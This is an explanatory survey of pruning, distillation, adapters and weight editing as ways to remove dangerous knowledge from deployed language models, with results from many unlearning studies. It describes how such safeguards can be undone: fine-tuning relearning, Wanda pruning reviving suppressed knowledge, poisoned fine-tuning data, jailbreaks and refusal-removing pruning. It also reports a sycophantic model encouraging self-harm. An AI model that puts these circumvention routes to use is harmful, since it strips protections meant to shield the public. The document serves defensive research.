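# Pruning, distillation, adapters and weight editing as ways to limit misuse of a deployed language model

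## What it means to change a model already in use

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on text. People use these models to write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, but some use them to write malicious code and phishing emails. A developer that learns of such misuse can ban accounts or filter the model's inputs or outputs. It can also change the model itself, and researchers have developed four broad ways to do this: pruning, distillation, adapters and weight editing.

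How much a change achieves depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

### Weights, neurons and training

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks with a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds something to it. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, so the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun it stands for. The layer's multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

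An MLP consists of neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced a way of reading them as entries in a memory, each with a key and a value, and Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the computation in that form:

y = H₁v₁ + H₂v₂ + … + Hₙvₙ, where Hᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the MLP's input vector and y is its output vector. The key kᵢ is a row of weights belonging to neuron i, and the product x · kᵢ is large when the input resembles the pattern in the key. A fixed function σ (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero) converts that product into the neuron's activation, Hᵢ. The value vᵢ is a column of weights, which the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Setting vᵢ to zero removes neuron i's contribution for every input and leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged.

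The smallest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has about 8 billion weights in 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the width of the MLP, which gives 458,752 for this model.

Some neurons matter far more for one task than for others. Naganna and colleagues looked for the neurons that three Llama models use for arithmetic, posing the same sums as equations, Python code and word problems. The neurons they found for each format overlapped most when they kept only the top 50 to 100 per layer. They also cite earlier experiments in which disabling arithmetic neurons severely impaired arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. Misuse is harder to isolate than arithmetic, because writing a phishing email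 draws on much the same skills as writing an honest one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) warn in *SECNEURON* that training optimises a model for many tasks at once, so cutting the neurons for one task may damage others.

Training happens in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Post-training adjusts the weights in the same way on much smaller sets of examples, so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse requests, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it to comply with them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites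 evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that removing it afterwards is difficult.

### Four kinds of change

- Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Developers mostly prune to make a model smaller and cheaper, but targeted pruning picks out the parts that matter most for an unwanted behaviour and least for everything else.
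- Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher no longer displays an unwanted ability, the student may never acquire it.
- An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. It can make the model refuse certain requests, and the developer can detach it again unless someone has merged it into the original weights.
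- Weight editing computes a small change to chosen weights so that particular inputs give a new output. The aim is to replace the model's response to certain requests and leave its other answers alone.

*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) defines model modification as selectively altering a trained model's parameters without retraining it from scratch. Pruning and weight editing fit this definition. An adapter leaves the old parameters in place and adds new ones, while distillation can mean training a whole second model, which is why its resource needs look so different. Any of the four can be used for unlearning, the usual name for making a trained model lose specified knowledge or abilities.

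A filter is a separate program that reads the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) leaves output guardrails and moderation filters out of its catalogue of 48 techniques because they do not modify the model. This distinction makes little difference to the user of a hosted model, who cannot remove the filter. Someone who downloads the model also gets any changes made to its weights, but can run it without the filter. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable.

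### Speed and selectivity

Speed means the time and computation needed to get from the decision to change a model to a changed model ready for use. Researchers tend to report computation, either as a count of arithmetic operations or, as in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), as a percentage of the computation needed to retrain the model. A developer responding to an incident cares more about clock time. Less computation does not always mean less time, because a large job finishes sooner on more machines, and even a very small edit still has to go through testing and whatever else the incident response plan requires.

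The computation used to modify a model is also a poor guide to how much the model changes. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI set a threshold for modifications at one third of the original training computation. Afdideh and colleagues report the objection that such a threshold may miss knowledge editing, which can alter behaviour substantially with negligible computation.

Selectivity is how far a change reduces the unwanted behaviour while leaving legitimate behaviour as it was. To measure it, researchers assemble a forget set, examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of what it should keep. Kashyap and colleagues write the goal as minimising

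(average loss on the retain set) − (average loss on the forget set)

where loss is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. A single combined number can hide a bad bargain, because a very large loss on the forget set can pay for a good deal of damage elsewhere. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, note that simply running training in reverse on the forget set can badly degrade the whole model, and that many methods add a retain term to hold it together.

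So it is better to compare the drop in the forget score with the drop in the retain score. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of the forget questions correctly on a four-option test before the change and 27 percent after it, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The change was selective if the retain score fell by one point, but if it fell by fifteen, the developer has mostly damaged the model's general abilities.

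Researchers usually add a general benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scores 69.4 percent. When a change damages a model broadly, one benchmark can stand in for several. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered the weights or internal representations of many models and checked their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. When that score fell by at least 10 percent, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

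Narrow damage is hard to see in an average score. A model that dropped from 69 percent to pure guessing in one of the 57 subjects would lose less than a point on the average across subjects, which a reader would probably put down to noise. The retain set therefore needs to include material closely related to what is forbidden. *DETER* (2026) does this by suppressing medical knowledge and checking what happens to biology. The hardest cases are abilities that share nearly everything with the forbidden one, as defensive cybersecurity does with offensive hacking.

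The forget set also needs to be chosen carefully, because a model that fails a question in one wording may still answer it in another. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes unlearning methods that work poorly even when users simply ask in plain language in a different format.

### Two meanings of undoing a change

Invertibility is how easily someone can undo a change, and it depends on who is trying to undo it. This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Wang and colleagues call unlearning, distillation and pruning "inherently irreversible", while Lee and colleagues, writing in the same year, say that current unlearning methods "can be reverted easily with a few steps of finetuning".

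Wang and colleagues consider a developer that has removed an ability from a model and later wants to restore it, perhaps for a customer with the right licence. A pruned model contains no record of the deleted weights, so unless the developer kept a copy, it has to train the model again. If different customers need different abilities, it also has to maintain and distribute several versions. Lee and colleagues consider an attacker who has the changed weights and some examples of the forbidden material. The attacker doesn't need the exact original weights, only a model that does the forbidden task well enough. Fine-tuning can produce one quickly if much of what supported the ability is still in place.

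Rollback is the developer's own reversal of a change, which the developer usually wants to be easy because changes go wrong. Tampering is the reversal of a safety change by someone who holds the weights or can fine-tune the model, and the developer wants that to be hard. To assess rollback, the developer only needs to check whether the old weights still exist and how long it would take to restore them. Adapters make rollback easier. *Locket* (2025) attaches its adapters to a base model that never changes, and claims that this makes it more reversible than methods that modify the base weights. An attacker who holds the base model and a separate adapter can also leave the adapter off, without any training.

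Tampering takes more work to measure. The standard method is a relearning test, in which researchers fine-tune the changed model on the forget set and record how quickly the ability returns. In their initial experiments, Lee and colleagues fine-tune for 500 steps, repeat this at several learning rates (how much each step changes the weights), and take the highest score from any run. They then compare the result with an "oracle", a model trained from the start without the forbidden material.

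The comparison matters because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this laborious. If a changed model needs about as much retraining as the oracle to regain an ability, the ability has been removed; if it recovers much faster, the ability was only suppressed. Asking the model questions cannot distinguish removal from suppression, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cautions that a low score straight after unlearning may reflect suppression alone.

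Suppression is still worth having against some attackers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts unlearning into three levels according to the attacker's access. At the lowest level, the model no longer produces the forbidden outputs under ordinary prompting, which holds against people who can only send ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the method has weakened the knowledge inside the model without entirely removing it. The highest level is true forgetting, which would hold even against someone with the weights and remains an open problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require removal. Relying on suppression for harmful knowledge seems reasonable for a hosted model, but it is much too lenient for an open-weight model, because the attacker has the weights.

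### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model routinely keeps the old weights, so it can always roll back an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to a previous version. Users had never held the weights, so they lost access to the faulty version as soon as OpenAI stopped serving it.

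Attackers have less access to a hosted model. They can send prompts and read the answers. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the provider trains a version of the model on them. This gives attackers a way to tamper with the model. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can get past a provider's checks on the data, for example by mixing a few harmful examples into an otherwise benign set. But the provider still runs the resulting model and can withdraw it or close the service.

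None of this applies to open weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads at over 3 million a month. If OpenAI published a corrected version, existing copies would not change. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access and to monitor or moderate use among the distinctive properties of downloadable models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers of released models cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source, so they may never learn that something needs fixing.

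If a developer prunes a dangerous ability out of an open-weight model a month after release, anyone who wants the ability can still use the original file, however good the pruning is. Taking that file down makes it harder to find, which helps somewhat against casual misuse, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. A change to an open-weight model therefore protects only if the original was never public. Even then, the changed weights have to withstand tampering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

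For a developer that intends to publish its weights, the only good time to use any of these methods is therefore before release. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer first offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses. If the developer serves the model from its own machines during that stage, it can find misuse, change the weights and test the result while it still holds the only copy.

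## General-purpose pruning: Wanda and SparseGPT

A language model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes, and Frantar and Alistarh (2023) estimate in *SparseGPT* that running one takes at least five data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Pruning can reduce these requirements, but the methods that worked on smaller networks relied on extensive retraining, which is too expensive at this scale. SparseGPT and Wanda, another method from the same year, need no retraining, so a developer can apply either to a finished model in hours or less. This speed makes them natural candidates for changing a misused model, but both were designed only for compression, which severely limits their usefulness against misuse.

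### How Wanda scores a weight

Magnitude pruning, the traditional approach, removes the weights closest to zero. It works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh tested it on OPT, an openly available model with 175 billion weights, and found that it preserved accuracy only up to 10 percent sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). Accuracy collapsed beyond 30 percent sparsity.

The trouble is that a weight's effect also depends on the input it multiplies. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few of the numbers passing between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight attached to one of these can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore built Wanda around a score that includes both:

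Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and |Wᵢⱼ| is its absolute value. ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over every token in a sample of text. A weight of 0.2 whose input has a norm of 10 scores 2, and a weight of 0.9 whose input has a norm of 1 scores 0.9. Wanda therefore removes the 0.9 weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 weight first.

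Wanda compares each weight only with others in the same row of the matrix, all of which feed the same output. At 50 percent sparsity, it removes the lower-scoring half of each output's incoming weights. Sun and colleagues found that this consistently works better for language models than ranking all the weights in a layer together.

The text sample, or calibration set, consists of 128 passages from C4, a collection of web text. The model processes them once, layer by layer. Wanda prunes each layer before passing its output to the next, so the scores in later layers reflect the earlier pruning. The method needs no gradients (the values used in training to adjust each weight), and it leaves the surviving weights unchanged. For LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of Llama 3 with 7 billion weights, computing the scores took 0.54 seconds, not counting the pass through the text.

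At 50 percent sparsity, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 percent to 54.2 percent with Wanda and to 46.9 percent with magnitude pruning. Larger models lost less accuracy with Wanda, and the 65-billion-weight version dropped from 67.0 to 66.7 percent.

The formula has no term for whether a weight helps the model write harmful text, such as phishing emails, or harmless text. Pruning keeps the weights that contribute strongly to processing ordinary web text. It removes dangerous knowledge only where that knowledge happens to rely on weights that score low on such text, and it also removes useful knowledge that relies on the same weights.

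### How SparseGPT compensates for removed weights

SparseGPT also prunes layer by layer with a calibration set, but it adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. Suppose two inputs are almost always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.5. If SparseGPT removes the first weight, it can raise the second to about 0.8, and the output hardly changes.

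In general, many inputs overlap partially, so the method needs a record of how they relate. This is a matrix H, whose entry for any two inputs is the sum of their products over all the calibration tokens. When SparseGPT removes weight wₘ from a row, the best adjustment to the other weights in the row and the error that remains are

adjustment = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · (column m of H⁻¹)

error = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

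where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and [H⁻¹]ₘₘ is its m-th diagonal entry. The error also serves as the pruning score, since a weight with a small error is one that the others can replace. If the inputs were entirely unrelated, no adjustment would help and the error would equal the square of Wanda's score. Wanda is in effect a version of SparseGPT that ignores the relations between inputs.

Computing the ideal adjustment separately for every row would take far too long for a large model. SparseGPT works through the columns of a matrix from left to right and adjusts only the weights to the right of the current column, so all the rows can share the same sequence of inverse matrices. This let Frantar and Alistarh prune models of about 175 billion weights on a single GPU in under 4.5 hours. SparseGPT is still much slower than Wanda, and takes 203 seconds to compute the scores for LLaMA-7B.

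SparseGPT's adjustments bring little benefit at moderate sparsity. Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda.

### Unstructured, 2:4 and structured pruning

Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight. It does the least damage for a given sparsity, but it leaves zeros scattered through the matrix, where ordinary hardware can't easily skip them.

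In 2:4 pruning, at most two of every four consecutive weights may be non-zero, a pattern that recent NVIDIA GPUs can use to run models faster. In Sun and colleagues' test, it made LLaMA-7B run 1.24 times as fast. But the restriction also removes some useful weights, which lowered accuracy to 48.5 percent, nearly six points below unstructured pruning at the same sparsity. Wanda and SparseGPT can both do either kind of pruning.

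Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. The matrices become smaller, so the model runs faster on ordinary hardware, but removing so many weights together makes it harder to preserve accuracy.

### Dangerous knowledge and general ability fall together

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 at six levels of sparsity. It measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions about biological and cyber threats, and general ability with MMLU. Random guessing scores 25 percent on either test. The table gives the results for pruning alone, in percent.

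| Sparsity | Wanda: WMDP | Wanda: MMLU | SparseGPT: WMDP | SparseGPT: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| 25% | 56 | 61 | 56 | 61 |
| 35% | 54 | 58 | 54 | 58 |
| 45% | 50 | 52 | 51 | 54 |
| 55% | 36 | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| 65% | 26 | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| 75% | 26 | 23 | 26 | 23 |

WMDP and MMLU scores fall at almost the same rate. At 55 percent sparsity with Wanda, the model keeps about a third of its original margin over guessing on both tests. Pruning enough to remove the dangerous knowledge also removes the other knowledge that MMLU covers. SparseGPT's adjustments clearly help the model retain more at 55 percent sparsity, but what it retains includes the dangerous knowledge.

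RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method designed for unlearning, did far better on the same model than Wanda or SparseGPT did at any level of pruning. It trains the model to produce scrambled internal vectors when it processes text on the forbidden subject. This lowered the WMDP score to 29 percent and left the MMLU score at 57 percent.

### Pruning before or after another change

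Developers may still want to prune a model to cut costs after making it safer, or make a pruned model safer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried both orders. Besides RMU, they used gradient difference, which trains the model to predict dangerous text less well while a retain term preserves its predictions on ordinary text. Their results with Wanda at 45 percent sparsity are below.

| Changes, in order | WMDP | MMLU |
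|---|---|---|
| Wanda only | 50 | 52 |
| RMU only | 29 | 57 |
| RMU, then Wanda | 29 | 48 |
| Wanda, then RMU | 39 | 52 |
| Gradient difference only | 26 | 52 |
| Gradient difference, then Wanda | 46 | 51 |
| Wanda, then gradient difference | 50 | 53 |

RMU's effect survived pruning, but RMU worked less well on a model that was already pruned. Gradient difference did worse in both orders. It had no effect on a pruned model. When it was applied first, it reduced the WMDP score almost to guessing, but pruning with Wanda then restored most of the lost knowledge. The pruned model scored 46 percent, compared with 50 percent for a model that had never undergone unlearning.

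Pruning can't have supplied missing knowledge, so gradient difference must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Perhaps the suppression relied on changes that Wanda removed. At 25 percent sparsity MMLU also rose, from 52 to 58, which fits with pruning having partly undone the unlearning. SparseGPT did not restore the knowledge, and WMDP stayed at 28 percent after 45 percent pruning. The result depends on the particular pair of unlearning and pruning methods. It is still worrying for open-weight models, because someone with the weights could run Wanda with little compute and only ordinary web text.

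The order of editing and pruning also mattered. The researchers gave the model batches of 50 new facts and scored its answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.65 when they fine-tuned the facts in and then pruned to 45 percent sparsity with Wanda, but 0.94 when they pruned first. Order had a less consistent effect with MEMIT, which calculates changes to chosen weights directly. At 25 percent sparsity, the MEMIT score was 0.70 with pruning last and 0.95 with pruning first, but at 45 percent the order made almost no difference.

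General benchmarks showed little sign of such losses. Pruning a MEMIT-edited model to 25 percent reduced its edit score by about a fifth but its MMLU score by only two points.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues give somewhat inconsistent advice. Their main results favour unlearning before compression, but after combining pruning, unlearning and editing, they recommend compressing early, then unlearning, then editing. The recommendations differ because they prioritise preserving different things. In the three-way experiments on the base model, sequences that began with pruning left WMDP at about 31 percent, against about 28 percent for the others, but kept MMLU one or two points higher. The WMDP gap was wider on the instruction-tuned Llama 3. A developer whose main concern is misuse should accept the small loss on MMLU and unlearn first, preferably with RMU.

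### Redundant attention heads and memorised text

Dangerous knowledge seems to share its weights with everything else. Pruning for efficiency could be more selective against a behaviour that relies mainly on parts the model can lose with little harm to its performance. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports a possible example in verbatim memorisation, where a model given the start of a training passage continues it word for word. Such memorisation matters for privacy and copyright.

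One experiment trained an on/off switch for every attention head in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, for 1,000 steps while leaving the weights fixed. The training rewarded turning heads off but penalised any worsening in the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. It did not specifically target memorised passages.

The procedure turned off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads. The original model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly for 5,540 passages when given the first 32. Pruning reduced that number to 473, a drop of 91.5 percent, and improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16.

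Turning off the same number of heads at random reduced memorisation even further, to 330 passages, but perplexity rose to 146.82. A model that predicts text this badly can recite little of anything, so the low count is not evidence that random pruning works. At least one set of GPT-2-XL figures for random pruning also looks wrong, because the paper reports exactly the same memorisation counts for a second experiment that removed far fewer heads.

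The comparison on Pythia-2.8B, another open model, is more informative. Pruning the chosen heads cut the count from 20,000 to 2,875 and slightly improved perplexity, from 7.56 to 7.32. Pruning random heads cut the count to 4,326 and raised perplexity to 18.30.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest a mechanism. On memorised passages, many heads put nearly all their attention on a single earlier token, often the same one, and the model becomes unusually confident about what comes next. Removing heads roughly halved this extra confidence but had little effect on other text. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

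This success may not carry over to preventing misuse, because a model can lose the exact wording of a passage and still explain what it said. The test also used only the model's most probable continuation, so longer prompts or random sampling might recover more. The researchers call the method a mitigation rather than unlearning because the weights remain in place, and anyone who has them can turn the heads back on. They checked each pruned model only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so it is unknown what else the model lost.

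### Refusals can become stronger or weaker

Pruning may also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight chat models. They placed 225 harmful tasks inside ten jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and counted how often each model still refused.

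LLaMA-2 Chat, which had the most safety training, refused more often as sparsity rose to 20 percent, with an average gain of 8.5 percent across five kinds of harm. At 30 percent sparsity, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna also refused more often up to 20 percent sparsity, but Mistral, the least resistant of the three at the start, barely changed. Up to 20 percent sparsity, pruning seems to have reinforced refusals where training had already made them fairly reliable.

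The gain at 20 percent sparsity came with little loss of general ability, as LLaMA-2 Chat's MMLU score fell only from 48.3 to 47.5. Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning made the model less easily distracted by the elaborate stories in jailbreaks. But the improvement depended on which layers were pruned, and pruning the MLPs or the whole model helped less. Their test of automatically generated jailbreaks adds little evidence because it used only ten requests. Four succeeded against the original model, none at 30 percent sparsity and four again at 40 percent.

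However, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, cite earlier work suggesting that pruning may disproportionately damage the parts of a model responsible for safety. Their own experiments show how easily such damage could go unnoticed. They gave the original small GPT-2 model sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is handing something over, so that the right next word is "Mary". The model preferred the right name 94.8 percent of the time.

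After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of its MLP neurons, GPT-2 succeeded at the task only 17.7 percent of the time, far worse than guessing, although all 26 attention heads known to handle the task were intact. Randomly removing 30 percent of the attention heads instead left it with a higher success rate (36.4 percent) but much worse perplexity (140.1 against 74.6), so the model with better perplexity was worse at the task. GPT-2 is tiny and magnitude pruning is cruder than Wanda, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Still, a developer who prunes a chat model should test its refusals directly.

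Pruning aimed at refusals changes the refusal rate much more than general-purpose pruning does. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports an increase from 55.7 to 93.2 percent on one set of harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning that reduces refusals by removing the weights that suppress harmful answers.

### Restoring a pruned model

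General-purpose pruning is among the quickest ways to change a model's weights, but its speed is little help in an incident if it damages legitimate uses as much as misuse. Its one advantage for a hosted model is that the developer can undo a mistake by restoring the original weights. Undoing Wanda would require saving only the removed values, but SparseGPT also changes the remaining weights, so undoing it requires a full copy of the original.

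Someone who has only the pruned weights can't calculate the missing values, but can train the model to do without them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their half-pruned LLaMA-7B on general text and kept every removed weight at zero. Training only a small adapter for twelve hours on one GPU raised accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. Training all the remaining weights for three days on four GPUs raised it to 58.2 percent, about two thirds of the way back to the original 60.0.

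These runs measured general ability, so they don't show how quickly dangerous knowledge would return. But since pruning removes both in similar proportions, there is little reason to expect dangerous knowledge to be harder to recover than general ability, especially for an attacker who trains on the relevant material. A developer that prunes an open-weight model for efficiency before release should therefore repeat its misuse and relearning tests on the pruned version, even if the full-sized model passed them.

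## Targeted pruning of neurons and single weights

Wanda scores weights on one sample of ordinary text. Targeted pruning adds a sample of the unwanted behaviour and compares how much each part of the model matters for each sample. Researchers have tried this with whole neurons, to remove a skill, and with single weights, to stop a model from writing harmful answers. Pruning single weights has worked much better, though the difference may be due as much to the behaviour targeted as to the method.

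### Scoring neurons for a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill, has good datasets and poses little risk in a research setting. Their forget set was code from GitHub, and their retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out.

Most neurons have an activation at or near zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as a neuron's default and take departures from it as a sign that the neuron is contributing something. They tried four measures of a neuron's importance on a dataset:

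- I_freq is the share of inputs on which the activation is above zero.
- I_abs is the average absolute activation.
- I_rms is the square root of the average squared activation.
- I_std is the standard deviation of the activation.

If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 1 and 3, then I_freq is 0.5, I_abs is 1, I_rms is about 1.58 and I_std is about 1.22. The choice of measure mattered little in some models and substantially in others. I_abs was the most reliable overall, and most of the results use it.

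A neuron that matters for code may also matter for everything else, so the score that decides which neurons go is a ratio:

score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average absolute activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.9 on general text scores about 1, so it is pruned much later, even though it is more active on code than the first.

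Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They deleted the highest-scoring 2 percent of neurons, recalculated the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this for 50 steps. Recalculating helped slightly, perhaps because another part of a model sometimes takes over a task when the part that did it is removed.

### What removing code cost

The experiment used the language models OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, the largest of which had just under 7 billion weights. All are old and small by current standards, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

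In the largest OPT model, pruning reduced next-token accuracy by about 80 percent on code and about 20 percent on general text. Stopping earlier gave a better ratio, with reductions of about 35 percent on code and 5 percent on general text. This is clearly more selective than general-purpose pruning, which reduced dangerous knowledge and general ability together. But neither result would satisfy a developer with legitimate users, because the first badly damages the model's performance on ordinary text and the second may leave it able to write some code. Next-token accuracy can't show whether it still can, because it doesn't test whether the model's programs run.

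Closely related skills were harder to separate. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove Python and keep other programming languages, the performance losses on the two were more similar than with code and general text. Offensive and defensive cybersecurity would probably be even harder to separate.

Separability also varied between models. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons in the OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points. When they pruned units inside the attention heads, it was only 28.4. In the similar-sized Pythia model, the gaps were 46.2 for MLP neurons and 46.6 for attention units. Unlike Pythia, OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected it to do the opposite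 by encouraging redundancy. The model families differ in other ways, so dropout is only one possible explanation.

Removing toxicity did much less damage to other abilities than removing coding did. Deleting 0.5 percent of the MLP neurons and 0.5 percent of the attention neurons in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 lowered the share of toxic comments it generated from 1.5 percent to zero. Its MMLU score fell from 33.6 to 33.0. The model was rarely toxic before pruning, so this is a weak test, but it is an early hint that removing a manner of responding may do less collateral damage than removing a skill.

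All of these experiments ran on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The method uses activations rather than gradients, which take more compute to obtain. It also needs a dataset that cleanly captures the unwanted ability, which is an obstacle for something like manipulation.

Another weakness is that the ratio scores each neuron separately, while abilities often depend on combinations of neurons. *CLUE* (2025) warns that acting on every "important" neuron can damage unrelated abilities, such as recognising the sentiment of a text. It treats the choice of neurons as a logic problem, in which one ability may survive only if several neurons all stay unchanged, while another may disappear as soon as one neuron in a group changes. The solution sorts the neurons into those to forget, those to retain and those on which the two goals conflict, and *CLUE* treats each group differently.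 *SIMU* (2025) also starts by finding the neurons that contribute most to the forget set, but it then retrains only those. Both methods change weights without zeroing them, so they are closer to weight editing than to pruning.

### Pruned concepts return in other neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning was more likely to completely remove a behaviour than methods that hide it. They did not run a relearning test, because retraining large models was too expensive for them.

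*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this suspicion. It reports that widely used unlearning methods leave much of the target knowledge in place and create "spurious unlearning neurons" that suppress it. Later training can bring much of the knowledge back. Pruning with Wanda may have undone gradient-difference unlearning by disabling neurons like these. Deleting neurons can't create new ones that hide knowledge in this way.

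A model can relearn what pruning removed, using the neurons that are left. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using small models trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked every neuron by how differently it activated on place names and on other words, then pruned the top half.

In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the score on the naming task fell from 0.937 to 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After two more passes through the training data it had recovered to 0.915, and after eight to 0.928. Much of the concept reappeared in neurons in earlier layers, which tended to be neurons that had already responded to related words. They kept their old associations, so a single neuron then represented several concepts.

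This shows that a list of "place-name neurons" describes one trained model at one moment. Retraining can restore the ability without those neurons, so a developer who wants to prune it again will have to search for the neurons that now support it.

DistilBERT's recovery in two passes was not much faster than learning the task for the first time, which took only three. Lo and colleagues also retrained it on the full task, which gave it far more help than most attackers would need or have. In the small model DistilGPT2, removing half the neurons at random hurt performance on the task more than removing the place-name neurons did, which suggests that the neurons a task depends on most don't always rank highest.

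### How B-TAP chooses single weights

A neuron has thousands of weights, and some may contribute to harmful answers while others do something useful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore score every weight in the MLPs and attention heads individually, using their method B-TAP.

It starts with harmful requests paired with harmful answers. For each pair, the loss is

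L = −log p(answer | request)

which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The score of a weight W is then

I = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over all the pairs. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −0.5, so the loss rises by about −0.5 × −0.2 = 0.1. The harmful answer becomes roughly 10 percent less probable, so the weight had been making it more probable. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more probable. B-TAP prunes only weights with strongly negative scores. The earlier method that it adapts uses the absolute value of the score, so it would rank these two weights equally.

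The calculation is only an estimate, since it assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight moves to zero and that no other weight is removed. It is fast because one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all the weights for an example.

Orgad and colleagues took their harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. They disabled the model's refusals and recorded its answers. They used 412 requests for scoring and 100 for choosing the settings.

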